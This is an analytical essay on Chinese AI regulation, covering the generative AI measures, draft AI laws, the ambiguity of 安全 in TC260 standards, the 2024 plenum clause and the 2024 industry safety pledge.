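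She argues that the rules matter mainly for what they communicate. She borrows the idea of law's "expressive power" from the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who holds that a law can change behaviour without punishing anyone, by setting expectations and helping people coordinate. Much of the July measures fits this idea. They encourage companies and universities to work together, call for shared computing resources and public training data, and promise a "tolerant and cautious" approach. None of those clauses was in the April draft, which the CAC had issued alone. The agencies that joined it for the final version included the state planning commission and the science and industry ministries, all of which promote technology.

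The eight quick approvals are weaker evidence than they look. They came two weeks after the measures took effect, but the eight had probably been in the queue for longer, since lawyers told Bit Wise that some form of security assessment was already under way in the summer of 2023.

Zhang's own article contains some of the best evidence against a general claim of leniency. By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. That summer, before the new measures took effect, Apple had to remove more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. In 2018 the news app Toutiao had temporarily disappeared from app stores because its algorithm recommended content that officials found inappropriate. The pre-launch tests are further evidence. They are stricter than the text of the measures, which doesn't mention test accounts or repeated rounds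 of correction.

All these cases concern what the Chinese public can read or watch, which Zhang treats as an exception. According to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*, she considers the rules strict on speech and content but otherwise vague, with few enforceable protections against harm. The evidence does not contradict this narrower argument. It would be hard to defend if regulators regularly punished AI companies for discrimination or for misusing personal data. They have acted on privacy before, for example by banning apps in 2019, but that was before the slump that she thinks made officials more lenient.

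She does not expect the leniency to be permanent either. Between 2020 and 2022 Beijing punished its large technology companies with unusual speed, and she thinks a serious abuse of AI that threatened social stability could prompt a similar crackdown. Zhang (2025), in *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom*, calls the Chinese approach both business-friendly and volatile. This makes the theory harder to refute, since a mild year and a sudden crackdown would both fit it. She also thinks leniency is dangerous, because rules that lag behind the technology could lead to accidents or even disasters.

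### The AI law that scholars wrote

The State Council's legislative plan for 2023, published in the middle of that year, listed a draft Artificial Intelligence Law for submission to the legislature. A client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster (2023) had "AI Law on the Way" in its title. That was a fair summary of the plan, though Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* reported that a first draft might not appear until late 2024.

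Scholars were quicker to propose texts. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research, Ng describes one from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and another from a group led by Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. Both set special requirements for AI systems above a certain size and include exemptions for open-source AI. Ng accurately calls them expert drafts, because the scholars were offering suggestions for a law the government had announced, and neither text was before the legislature.

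A foreign reader could easily mistake these scholars' drafts for a government draft. The State Council had promised an "AI Law", and then a complete text with numbered articles and a similar title appeared in translation. The drafters also sound official, because one group came from a state academy and Zhang Linghan sits on a United Nations advisory body on AI. If a report that "China's draft AI law" exempts open-source developers relies on one of these texts, it is describing an academic proposal.

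The official project meanwhile became less urgent. The State Council's 2024 plan again said that a draft law was being prepared. AI Safety in China (2025), Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that the 2025 plan, published in May, mentioned only advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI. The legislature's 2025 plan was just as general, calling for "legislative projects" on AI, as its 2024 plan had. A senior official of the legislature had already suggested in 2024 that he preferred flexible use of existing rules and local trials to an immediate national law.

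Zhang Linghan has argued in two Chinese newspapers that the plan is evolving and has not stalled. She says that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints and that AI requires changes to many laws, such as new provisions on assisted driving in the road traffic law. She expects small, targeted rules first and a comprehensive law eventually. She led the writing of one of the expert drafts, so she has an interest in the project continuing, but her account also fits what officials have done. In a white paper on national security published the same month as the 2025 plan, the State Council called for faster "AI-related legislation", which could mean many narrow rules or a single statute.

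China has continued to issue targeted rules on AI. In April 2026, a week after the industry ministry published its measures on AI ethics review, the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI services that simulate human companionship. The University of Cologne's law blog describes the companionship measures as the first national regulation in the world devoted to such services. A general AI law remains a long-term aim, and the rules companies must follow are still spread across separate measures.

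## Safety or security: the title of China's generative AI standard

The latest version of TC260's requirements for generative AI services, which companies use to assess a chatbot for filing, has 安全 ("safety" or "security") twice in its title: 网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求. CSET's translators rendered the first 安全 as part of "cybersecurity" and the second as "safety". The standard's own English title is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". Readers who see only CSET's title will probably expect rules about preventing harm to people, and those who see only the standard's own will probably expect rules about hackers, but much of the text covers neither subject.

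### Four versions

TC260 released the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, in October 2023. The final technical document followed in February 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China released a draft national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), that May. The finished standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

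| Version | Status | Long-term risks of AI | Bank of 2,000 test questions | Supply of chips and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Draft technical document | No mention | Required, with no update schedule | No mention |
| February 2024 | Technical document | One sentence | Recommended, with monthly updates | Assessment required |
| May 2024 | Draft national standard | No mention | In an appendix "for reference", with monthly updates | Assessment required |
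| April 2025 | Recommended national standard | No mention | In an appendix "for reference", with monthly updates | No mention |

A statement that China requires companies to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly therefore doesn't exactly match any of the four texts. TC260's February 2024 document uses "should" for both the number and the monthly update, and failing to meet a "should" provision does not affect a company's overall result. Regulators may still expect the full question bank, since companies submit test questions with their filing.

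CSET's English version of the 2025 standard is dated May 2026, nearly seven months after the standard took effect. Until then, the newest version available from CSET was the draft from May 2024.

### CSET's reason for "safety"

In almost identical notes to all four translations, CSET explains that 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". It uses "safety" in most cases because, it says, the authors are mainly concerned with preventing "accidents or unforeseen problems", not deliberate abuse or sabotage.

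This describes many of the rules reasonably well, since they deal with the data that go into a model and the answers it gives in ordinary use. When a company's chatbot insults an ethnic group, it usually does so by accident.

There is also support for the committee's choice of "security". The committee works on cybersecurity, and the document takes its basic definitions from an information security glossary. Some of the rules are plainly about deliberate abuse. The February 2024 document calls for companies to suspend service to a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard requires regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave, and monitoring for malicious inputs.

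CSET's distinction depends on what causes a problem, but the English word "security" can also depend on what needs protecting. Suppose a chatbot, with no prompting, writes an essay in favour of overthrowing the socialist system. This is an accident for the company, so it would be a matter of safety under CSET's note, but for the Party it is a matter of state security whatever the cause.

CSET's own summaries fit poorly with its note, where the phrase "accidents or unforeseen problems" gives little hint of censorship. Its introduction to the May 2024 draft treats content that the Party finds objectionable as the main concern. The examples range from criticism of the Party's monopoly on power to pornography, defamation and copyright infringement, which many other governments also restrict. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, introducing a related draft on training data, explains that "safety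 and security" there includes censorship of content critical of Party rule.

The note can also get separated from the translation. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces CSET's translation under the "Safety" title and warns that it may omit translators' notes. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* uses "security" for the 2023 draft and calls it a national standard, although it was only a draft technical document. Geopolitechs (2024), in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, uses "safety" in the headline but "Security" in its translation of the standard's title. A researcher who searches for only one of these words could miss relevant commentary.

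### What the 31 risks cover

Every version lists 31 risks in the same five groups. The first group is violations of the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of national virtues. The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

| Group | Number | Examples | Closest English word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | Security (of the state) for about half, neither for most of the rest |
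| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | Safety, if it includes unfair treatment |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | Mostly neither |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, misuse of personal information | Safety for health, security for personal data, neither for the rest |
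| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or counselling | Safety |

Only three of the 31 risks are about safety in the everyday sense. One is harm to someone's health, and the other two are kinds of bad answer in services such as medicine. None of the 31 is about an AI system that escapes control.

The question bank gives discrimination slightly more weight than politics. A company should write at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The minimums come to 400 questions on core socialist values, 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else, and the company can allocate the remaining 870 of the 2,000. The list of forbidden keywords gives more weight to politics, with at least 1,600 for core socialist values and at least 900 for discrimination, out of at least 10,000.

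To test a model, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. That threshold is plausible for a content filter, but it would be alarmingly low for a test of whether a chatbot helps people make nerve gas.

In another test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a further set that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, its history, its "heroic martyrs", gender and health. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question. The chatbot has to give politically acceptable answers, and neither "safety" nor "security" describes that requirement.

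The rules on training data work in a similar way. Before collecting data from a source, the company checks a sample, and it must not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or unhealthy. It checks again after collection. Later, people inspect at least 4,000 items, of which 96 per cent must pass, and software inspects at least a tenth of all the data, of which 98 per cent must pass. Other rules cover copyright, consent for the use of personal information, and the training of the workers who label data.

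### One phrase translated three ways

The October 2023 draft begins by stating its scope, which includes requirements for 语料安全. 语料 ("corpus") is the material a model learns from. The table gives three possible translations of the phrase and what a reader who read no further would probably infer from each.

| Translation | Likely inference |
|---|---|
| Corpus safety | Companies must keep harmful material out of the data so that the model does not hurt its users |
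| Corpus security | Companies must protect the data from theft, leaks and tampering |
| Corpus safety/security | Companies may have to do either or both |

The chapter on 语料安全 in TC260's draft covers where data come from, what they contain and who labels them. It has no rule against theft, so "corpus safety" is clearly a better translation than "corpus security", which would lead an engineer to protect the data from thieves. But "corpus safety" could still mislead. An engineer who understood it in the usual English sense might remove recipes for explosives and leave in essays on Taiwanese independence, and the corpus could then fail the inspection. Writing "corpus safety/security" would keep the engineer from assuming too much, but it wouldn't indicate what to remove.

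CSET's translators did not choose consistently between "safety" and "security", although the same translation company and the same editor worked on all four versions. In the May 2024 draft, a chapter called "Training Data Security Requirements" contains sections on "Data Source Safety" and "Data Content Security". In the 2025 standard, the requirement to keep a model's training computers separate from those that serve the public comes under "Model Environment Security", but the appendix that explains how to test this requirement calls it "Model Environment Safety". A new section on models that run on a user's own device requires a "security module" that uses keyword lists to carry out "safety reviews" and keeps "safety logs".

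If these all translate 安全, as seems likely, a reader of the English will see distinctions that the Chinese does not make. Few of the individual choices are wrong. Chinese uses 安全 for both a computer network and a chatbot's answers, where an English writer would naturally say "security" for the first and "safety" for the second.

### The sentence on long-term risks

One sentence in the February 2024 document interested people who follow frontier risk. Under it, companies should pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. They should also watch for the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. CSET translates the malware and weapons risks as "security risks", following its rule on deliberate abuse, but people in AI safety would call them safety risks.

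The sentence uses the word "shall", but the document includes no test of whether a company has obeyed it. The self-assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, and the sentence is in chapter 4. The 31 risks do not include self-copying AI or chemical weapons, so the question bank does not have to cover them.

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do work similar to that of the British and American AI safety institutes, points out the lack of testing requirements and reports that the first draft of the national standard omitted the sentence. Its summary, however, places the sentence in "an initial draft", and a reader who checked the October 2023 draft would not find it there. The sentence appears only in the finished technical document of February 2024, and the 2025 standard did not restore it.

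Someone who read only one version could quote an official document correctly and still give a misleading account. A reader of the February 2024 text might report that China obliges its AI companies to guard against deceptive, self-copying machines, while a reader of the 2025 standard might report that the standards committee had no interest in such machines.

None of the versions explains the change. The drafters may have wanted a standard that inspectors could apply. The 2025 appendix sets out a method, an expected result and a pass or fail rule for most of its requirements, and "pay close attention" is hard to put in that form. The drafters may also have thought another document would suit the subject better, since TC260 published one on it in September 2024, four months after the draft. That publication is good evidence that the committee had not lost interest in the subject.

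### "Safety" in the Framework's title

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) is a voluntary guide to the risks of AI and ways to manage them. The committee wrote the English text itself, so it chose "safety" for this title within a year of choosing "security" for the same Chinese word in the generative AI requirements. A second version, released in September 2025, also has "safety" in its title.

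The intended audiences may explain the difference. The generative AI requirements are for companies and regulators in China. The Framework implements Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative and calls for cooperation with foreign governments and international organisations, many of which already talked about AI safety. This explanation is a guess, but analysts should be cautious about treating the English title as a sign that the committee had changed its subject.

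"Security" appears again at the start of the body, where the first principle calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy about relations between states. One section heading is "Safety and security risks", though most of the document uses only "safety risks". Another heading includes the phrase "economic and social security risks", which an English reader might take to be about pensions. The passage under it covers failures in systems such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis that endanger people, property and social stability.

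The Framework's "safety" is also broader than the usual English sense. Among "AI's inherent safety risks" it lists foreign export restrictions that could cut off supplies of chips and software, and under "information and content safety" it includes threats to "ideological security". It does cover the subjects of the abandoned sentence, such as help for non-experts who want to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also describes AI that copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans, but places this under "ethical risks", next to discrimination.

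The same mixture occurs outside TC260. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute, runs a platform called FlagEval for testing models. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives the institute's own English name for one test category, "Safety and values". The category includes "political security" (政治安全), "ideological security" (意识形态安全) and "cultural security" (文化安全), along with privacy, discrimination and physical harm. Under political security, a model should avoid content that "maliciously slanders" the Party and its leaders. A foreign analyst counting tests labelled "safety" would include this category.

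### The case for the slash

Ding uses the same slash as Sheehan in the title of ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The convention is older than the current argument over frontier AI. Graham Webster of DigiChina used "securely/safely" in his 2019 translation of an industry pledge.

The slash suits the CAICT report because the report covers a range of subjects. According to ChinAI, they include tricks for getting past a model's restrictions, floods of low-quality AI content, the criminal use of open-source tools, and failures to align AI with human values. Using only "safety" or "security" in the title would have misdescribed part of the report. The slash also lets people who don't read Chinese see that the translator had a choice to make, which a single word would hide.

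But Ding does not always use the slash. He writes "security risks" when he discusses the tricks, and he calls CAICT's set of tests for models a "safety benchmark". These choices are sensible because he is describing something specific. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* similarly keeps both words when translating the titles of Chinese sources, partly to save time, and comments on the choice in the main text where the ambiguity matters.

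Translating the word as "safety/security" can suggest doubt where the context has already settled the meaning, as in a rule about stolen passwords. It also gives readers only two meanings, and much of the generative AI standard fits neither. A reader told that Chinese chatbots must meet "safety/security requirements" could think of accidents and attacks but not of copyright or heroic martyrs, which the standard also covers.

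The slash is probably the best short solution for a title. In a discussion of a particular rule, stating what the rule protects and from what is more helpful. The rules on 语料安全, for example, are mostly about keeping illegal, politically unacceptable or improperly obtained material out of training data. Such a description is longer than "safety" or "security" and involves interpretation that some translators would prefer to leave to others, but readers can check it against the text.

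## One sentence from the 2024 Party plenum and the claim that Xi fears AI catastrophe

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a long plan of reforms that included one clause on AI 安全 (safety/security). Some foreign readers took it as a sign that worries about extreme risks from AI had reached China's leaders. The following month The Economist asked whether Xi Jinping was an "AI doomer", someone who expects AI to end in disaster. The clause and the texts that followed it are good evidence that AI 安全 rose on the Party's agenda, but weaker evidence of which dangers the leaders had in mind and very poor evidence of what Xi himself fears.

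### Twelve characters in a long document

The third full meeting, or plenum, of each Central Committee usually deals with economic and social policy, and the one in 1978 began China's market reforms. The official English text of the 2024 plenum's reform plan, *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (CPC Central Committee, 2024), comes from the Party's Institute of Party History and Literature. A Party official told reporters that the plan had 15 parts, 60 articles and more than 300 major reform measures (Science and Technology Daily, 2024). In *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, Bit Wise counts four mentions of AI: as an industry to promote, as generative AI to develop and manage, as a field for international cooperation, and in the clause on 安全.

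That clause reads 建立人工智能安全监管制度. English readers have met it in at least three versions.

| Translator | English version |
|---|---|
| The Party | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| Sheehan | "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" |
| CSIS, where a study guide quotes the clause | "establish an AI security regulatory system" |

The Chinese wording has no equivalent of "to ensure". It strings together the words for AI, safety/security, supervision and system without stating how they are related. 监管, which the Party translates as "oversight", is the ordinary word for what bank and drug regulators do, so Sheehan's "supervision and regulation" is closer. The official translation is still useful evidence that the Party's translators wanted foreigners to read "safety" here rather than "security".

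### What the clause stands next to

Sheehan's first reaction, on social media, was enthusiastic. Bit Wise quotes him calling the clause "the clearest indication we've seen" that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leadership. He was more careful in his Carnegie article of 27 August. He wrote that the clause left as much unclear as it clarified, and tried to infer from its context what kind of danger the Party meant.

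The clause is in a subsection on public security, within a large section on risks to national security. The subsection calls for better disaster prevention and emergency response. It also covers food and drug safety, and monitoring and early warning for biosafety and biosecurity. The next sentence has two halves, one on strengthening cybersecurity and the other on AI. The document addresses generative AI separately, in a passage on cyberspace and public opinion. Sheehan therefore concluded that the clause concerned large-scale threats to the public, similar to natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics. He was confident that it did not concern AI-generated content.

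The argument is good but limited. If the drafters had put the clause beside the line on generative AI, readers would naturally have taken it to be about censorship. But the neighbouring items are mixed. Food and drug regulators mostly deal with contaminated products and badly made medicines, which can injure thousands of people without threatening humanity. The closest neighbour, in the same sentence, is cybersecurity, which suggests a concern with hackers at least as much as with machines that escape control.

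Content and 安全 may also overlap more than the Resolution's layout implies. Party publishers later explained the clause to officials and cited breakthroughs in large models and generative AI as a reason for regulating. The regulator's existing 安全 tests for chatbots mostly cover content, and a new system could easily incorporate them. Sheehan is probably right about the clause's main purpose, but its place in the Resolution doesn't rule out content altogether.

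Sheehan reports that official commentaries differed on which risks they raised. An explainer that accompanied the decision mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but none of the frontier risks familiar from Western debate. An opinion article in People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, stressed the potential dangers of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology". This article is the best evidence that somebody close to the leadership connected the clause with frontier risk, but an opinion article can't settle what the Central Committee meant.

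Some Chinese scholars found an economic purpose in the same words. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, call the system both a necessary response to AI's risks and a first step toward removing institutional constraints and releasing new sources of growth. Their emphasis on growth is unsurprising, since they work at an institute of industrial economics. It is also plausible, because clear rules can help an industry sell its products.

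### From a study guide to Xi's beliefs

The Economist's evidence included a study guide for Party officials, known as cadres. The article's headline was a question, which can't be proved wrong, but many readers would have concluded from it that Xi fears an AI catastrophe, and that claim can be tested.

An argument based on a study guide depends on who wrote it, and the plenum produced more than one guide. Xinhua's *CPC plenum documents, study guides released* (2024) announced five books of documents and guides from three Party publishers. One guide, which CSIS has translated in part as *Guidebook on the Resolution of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) Central Committee*, collects essays by state councillors and ministers. Another is *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, from Study Press and Party Building Books Publishing Press. Question 97 in that book is why China needs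 a regulatory system for AI 安全.

If the magazine's guide was *100 Questions*, Xi did not write the passage on AI. CSIS attributes the book to teams at its two publishers and does not name Xi as an author or editor. One publisher is under the Party's propaganda department, and the other is under its organisation department, which manages officials' careers.

The answer to Question 97 does contain strong language. It tells officials to learn from past cases of "development first, governance later" and to give up "extensive growth at the expense of safety". It warns of "unpredictable security risks" in a disruptive technology and links AI to "the destiny of all mankind". A reader who saw these phrases on their own, under Xi's name, could reasonably conclude that he was worried.

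In the Chinese text, nearly all of this is the compilers' own wording. On AI risk, they credit Xi with telling officials to assess and prevent potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". He told the Politburo almost exactly the same thing in 2018, when few people thought he feared an AI catastrophe. The compilers also credit him with the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, but they do not quote him as saying anything new about danger.

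The strong phrases are milder in context, too. "Extensive growth" (粗放增长) is an economist's term for growth that comes from using more land, labour and materials rather than using them better. Chinese officials have long criticised such growth for its waste and pollution, and the remark about putting development before governance probably refers to the same history. The line about mankind's destiny opens a paragraph on diplomacy. It mentions American standards, European rules and the British safety summit, says China should take a leading role, and ends by opposing "walled gardens" and calling for countries to share technology.

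The guide also warns that AI may change the structure of employment, upset law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. Sheehan found three of these four dangers in the official explainer, in nearly the same words, so the explainer may well have been this guide. The list doesn't include bioweapons or machines that resist being switched off.

Inferring Xi's state of mind from this passage requires several assumptions. The easiest to accept is that the compilers wrote nothing he would object to, since their publishers answer to two central departments. But they could still have written much that he never thought about. It is harder to accept that a textbook for officials reveals a leader's private expectations, because it is meant to justify a decision the Party has already taken. The inference also requires "unpredictable" risks to mean catastrophic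 ones, which the guide's list does not support.

Xi signed another text about the plenum, the *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*. The passage Bit Wise quotes from it is about weak innovation and dependence on key technologies that others control. But Xi delivered the *Explanation* on behalf of the Political Bureau, so even this signed text is a poor guide to his private opinions.

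### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, nine months after the plenum, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. An anonymous writer for ChinaTalk explains that these sessions last about two hours and are mostly a lecture by an expert. Party staff may spend three months preparing the lecturer and hold up to three dress rehearsals. The sessions usually spread the leader's existing views and seldom introduce a policy, though some have come shortly before action, such as one on military governance in July 2023 that preceded a purge of generals.

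The readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), reports Xi's remarks in six paragraphs. Four are mainly about development, including chips, data, industry and talent, and one is about international cooperation. In the other, Xi says AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities, and asks officials to speed up work on laws, policies and ethical criteria and to build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". The Chinese headline mentions self-reliance (自立自强), applications (应用导向) and healthy, orderly development, but not risk.

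DigiChina asked specialists about the readout and published their answers the following week in *Forum*, by Webster, Loke and others. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the words on risk Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date" and expected regulation soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought it was the first time the leadership had described AI risks as unprecedented, and found it unusual for such a document to spend a whole paragraph on safety. Overall, though, they judged that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position.

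Others in the forum paid more attention to the rest of the text. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought it showed that China expected to compete with the United States by adopting AI rather than by racing to artificial general intelligence. Paul Triolo read the passage on chips and software as a direct response to American controls. Helen Toner was struck by how little had changed. The readout did not mention large language models, agents or any other recent development, let alone superintelligence.

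These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the specialists made different comparisons. Singer found the paragraph on risk stronger than earlier official statements about risk. Loke and Triolo pointed out that it was one of six paragraphs. Toner thought the whole readout looked old-fashioned given what had happened in AI since 2018. An analyst could accept all of this and report that Xi had spoken more firmly about risk in a speech mainly about something else.

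The new phrase about monitoring, early warning and emergency response also has a more ordinary history than it might seem to. Wagner and Zhou point out that the 2021 ethical norms and a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan refer to similar mechanisms. The Resolution had called for better risk monitoring and early warning across all of national security. *100 Questions* lists the fields that national security covers, from politics and nuclear matters to the deep sea and the polar regions, and describes early warning systems for weather disasters. In 2025 Xi asked for AI to have the kinds of systems that the Chinese state already uses, or wants to use, for many other hazards.

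This weakens an inference by ChinaTalk. Its writer noticed that the readout resembled documents from a new Chinese AI safety association, one of which proposed "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The writer concluded that the thinking of safety-minded experts was "finding resonance" at the top of the Party. That may be true, but officials who had never read those documents could have used the same words. Familiar vocabulary does have a practical advantage, since officials who run flood warning systems have some idea how to begin on one for AI.

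Analysts drew opposite conclusions from the choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition. AI Safety in China notes that he has rarely discussed large models in public, and Toner took his selection as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in the latest systems. ChinaTalk's writer recalled that Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and noted that technology had in the past caused "disasters for humanity". Gao Wen, the lecturer in 2018, had later written about catastrophic risk, so the writer thought both men seemed to take such risk seriously. Party staff shape these lectures in advance, so a lecturer's statements elsewhere are weak evidence of what the Politburo heard.

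### What has come of the clause

In September 2024, less than two months after the plenum, TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework, which gave foreign observers a candidate for the promised system. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) suggested that the Framework might clarify what the Party wanted. It describes the Framework's warning about AI that competes with humans for control as "the final flourish" on a long list that starts with more practical problems, such as crime, leaked state secrets and false information. It also compares the voluntary document to a roadmap or even a wishlist. The Framework officially implements the Global AI Governance Initiative, so its connection to the plenum clause rests mainly on timing and subject.

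In the spring of 2025, ChinaTalk judged that the clause had yet to bear "any substantive fruit" apart from the new safety association, which it considered mostly a place for talking to foreigners. The leadership's language spread faster than its institutions. In July 2025, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the pairing of unprecedented opportunities with unprecedented risks in its opening paragraph. By then the phrase was becoming standard, so an analyst who found it in a new document could infer less from it than Singer could in April.

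In January 2026 CAICT published a report on AI 安全 governance in industry. In the preface, CAICT begins with the State Council's "AI Plus" campaign of August 2025 to spread AI throughout society, then argues that growth will last only if a "safety core" (安全内核) is built into the "flywheel" of development. It describes defences for AI as still exploratory and says companies urgently need a framework for action. In May TC260 released guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications, which stress human leadership over AI systems, according to *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026).

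These texts, the filing procedure and the ethics reviews that ministries have introduced could together be counted as parts of an AI 安全 supervision and regulation system. They don't form a single system with one regulator, but the clause didn't require one. Its wording is so loose that officials could claim to have carried it out almost whatever they did, so later measures are weak evidence of what the drafters wanted in 2024.

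### The agenda, frontier risk and Xi

Good evidence shows that AI 安全 rose on the leadership's agenda, though the rise began before the plenum. PBS's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* reported on an earlier Party meeting, held after ChatGPT's release, that used nearly the same words about potential risks as the 2018 readout. The subject then got more attention, as a sentence that leaders had repeated for years became an item in a five-yearly reform plan and then a paragraph with specific mechanisms. In April 2025 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on national security in the Party's main theoretical journal. AI Safety in China reports that AI was the only technology he mentioned in his paragraph on technological change. None of this made AI 安全 a top priority, and in the 2024 plan it was one of more than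 300 measures.

Official concern probably includes frontier risk, but the evidence is much stronger for some parts of the state than for others. TC260's Framework covers loss of control and weapons, and the People's Daily article mentioned frontier safety. Researchers at a think tank under the science ministry warned in March 2025 that AI could help people design toxins or spread pathogens. The plenum clause and the 2025 readout mention none of these dangers. AI Safety in China suggests that Chen was concerned about loss of control because he repeated the formula "safe, reliable, and controllable", but this is weak evidence because the formula is so ambiguous.

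Chinese advocates of the idea have written as though they still had people to convince. Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar, argued in a Party-run journal in February 2025 that existential risks from AI must become part of the national security agenda. He would have had little reason to argue this if he thought the leadership had already adopted it. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, described the worst case as a "Chernobyl accident" in AI and complained that earlier research treated AI as an ordinary social risk. Because his school trains senior officials, a foreign reader could easily report the metaphor as Party thinking, although it is one student's proposal.

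Companies had apparently not received a clear instruction about catastrophe either. In April 2025 Alibaba and a standards institute under the industry ministry published a detailed account of Alibaba's safety practices. AI Safety in China found that it mostly covered compliance with Chinese rules and did not discuss catastrophic risks. If the plenum clause had been a firm order to prepare for such risks, a large developer would probably have addressed them nine months later.

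The claim that Xi personally fears catastrophe has the least evidence. Apart from the study guide, its supporters can point to a letter of praise he sent to Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who has warned about extreme risks. ChinaTalk mentions the letter as an encouraging sign, but also describes Yao as a leader in training China's scientists and engineers, which is reason enough for a president to write to him. The 2025 speech is better evidence, because Xinhua attributes the words "unprecedented risks" to Xi himself. But he did not name the risks or say how likely they were, so the phrase doesn't show that he expects a catastrophe.

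Xi's enthusiasm for AI does not refute the claim. A leader who feared very powerful AI might slow its development, or he might hurry to build it before a rival does. Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying that Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." For anyone who believes it, falling behind the United States in AI is a 安全 risk. Xi could have had that risk in mind in April 2025 as easily as the risk of AI that nobody can stop.

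## The 2024 industry pledge and China's AI safety institute

In December 2024, five months after the plenum, 17 Chinese companies signed commitments on AI 安全 (safety/security). Two months later, a group of Chinese research institutions presented themselves in Paris as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. One foreign analyst took the pledge as evidence that Chinese and Western developers agreed on the need for safeguards. Another replied that the companies' 安全 is mainly about political control.

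### What the companies promised

The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and a subsidiary of ByteDance. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, organised the pledge with CAICT and released it in Chinese and English. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) reproduces the English text, which contains six commitments.

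The companies promised to have "red-teaming experts" test their models before each release or update. Red-teaming means attacking a model as a hostile user would, to find how it fails. For large models, the testers are to focus on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The companies also promised to put a named leader in charge of safety and security, to watch for deliberately corrupted training data, and to test their own infrastructure for weaknesses.

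The pledge is looser on disclosure. Companies promised to disclose their safety and security measures and to tell the public about a model's capabilities, limitations and potential risks, for example in a service agreement. They did not promise to publish their red-teaming results.

The sixth commitment, on "frontier safety and security research", sounds closest to frontier risk. Its examples are "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, so "frontier" seems to refer to new kinds of product as much as to extreme danger. The pledge doesn't mention weapons, political content, or AI that deceives people.

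In July 2025 CAICT and other institutions released a revised version, which Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) prints in Chinese and English. The English text of the first five commitments is almost identical to the December version, so the Chinese is probably close to the December Chinese too. Where the Chinese has 安全团队, the December English has "safety teams" and the July English has "security and safety teams". CAICT's translators evidently decided that foreign readers needed both words.

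The translators also adjusted the text for foreign readers. Self-discipline is the key to gaining 社会信任 ("society's trust") in the Chinese version, but a foundation for gaining "the trust of the international community" in the English one.

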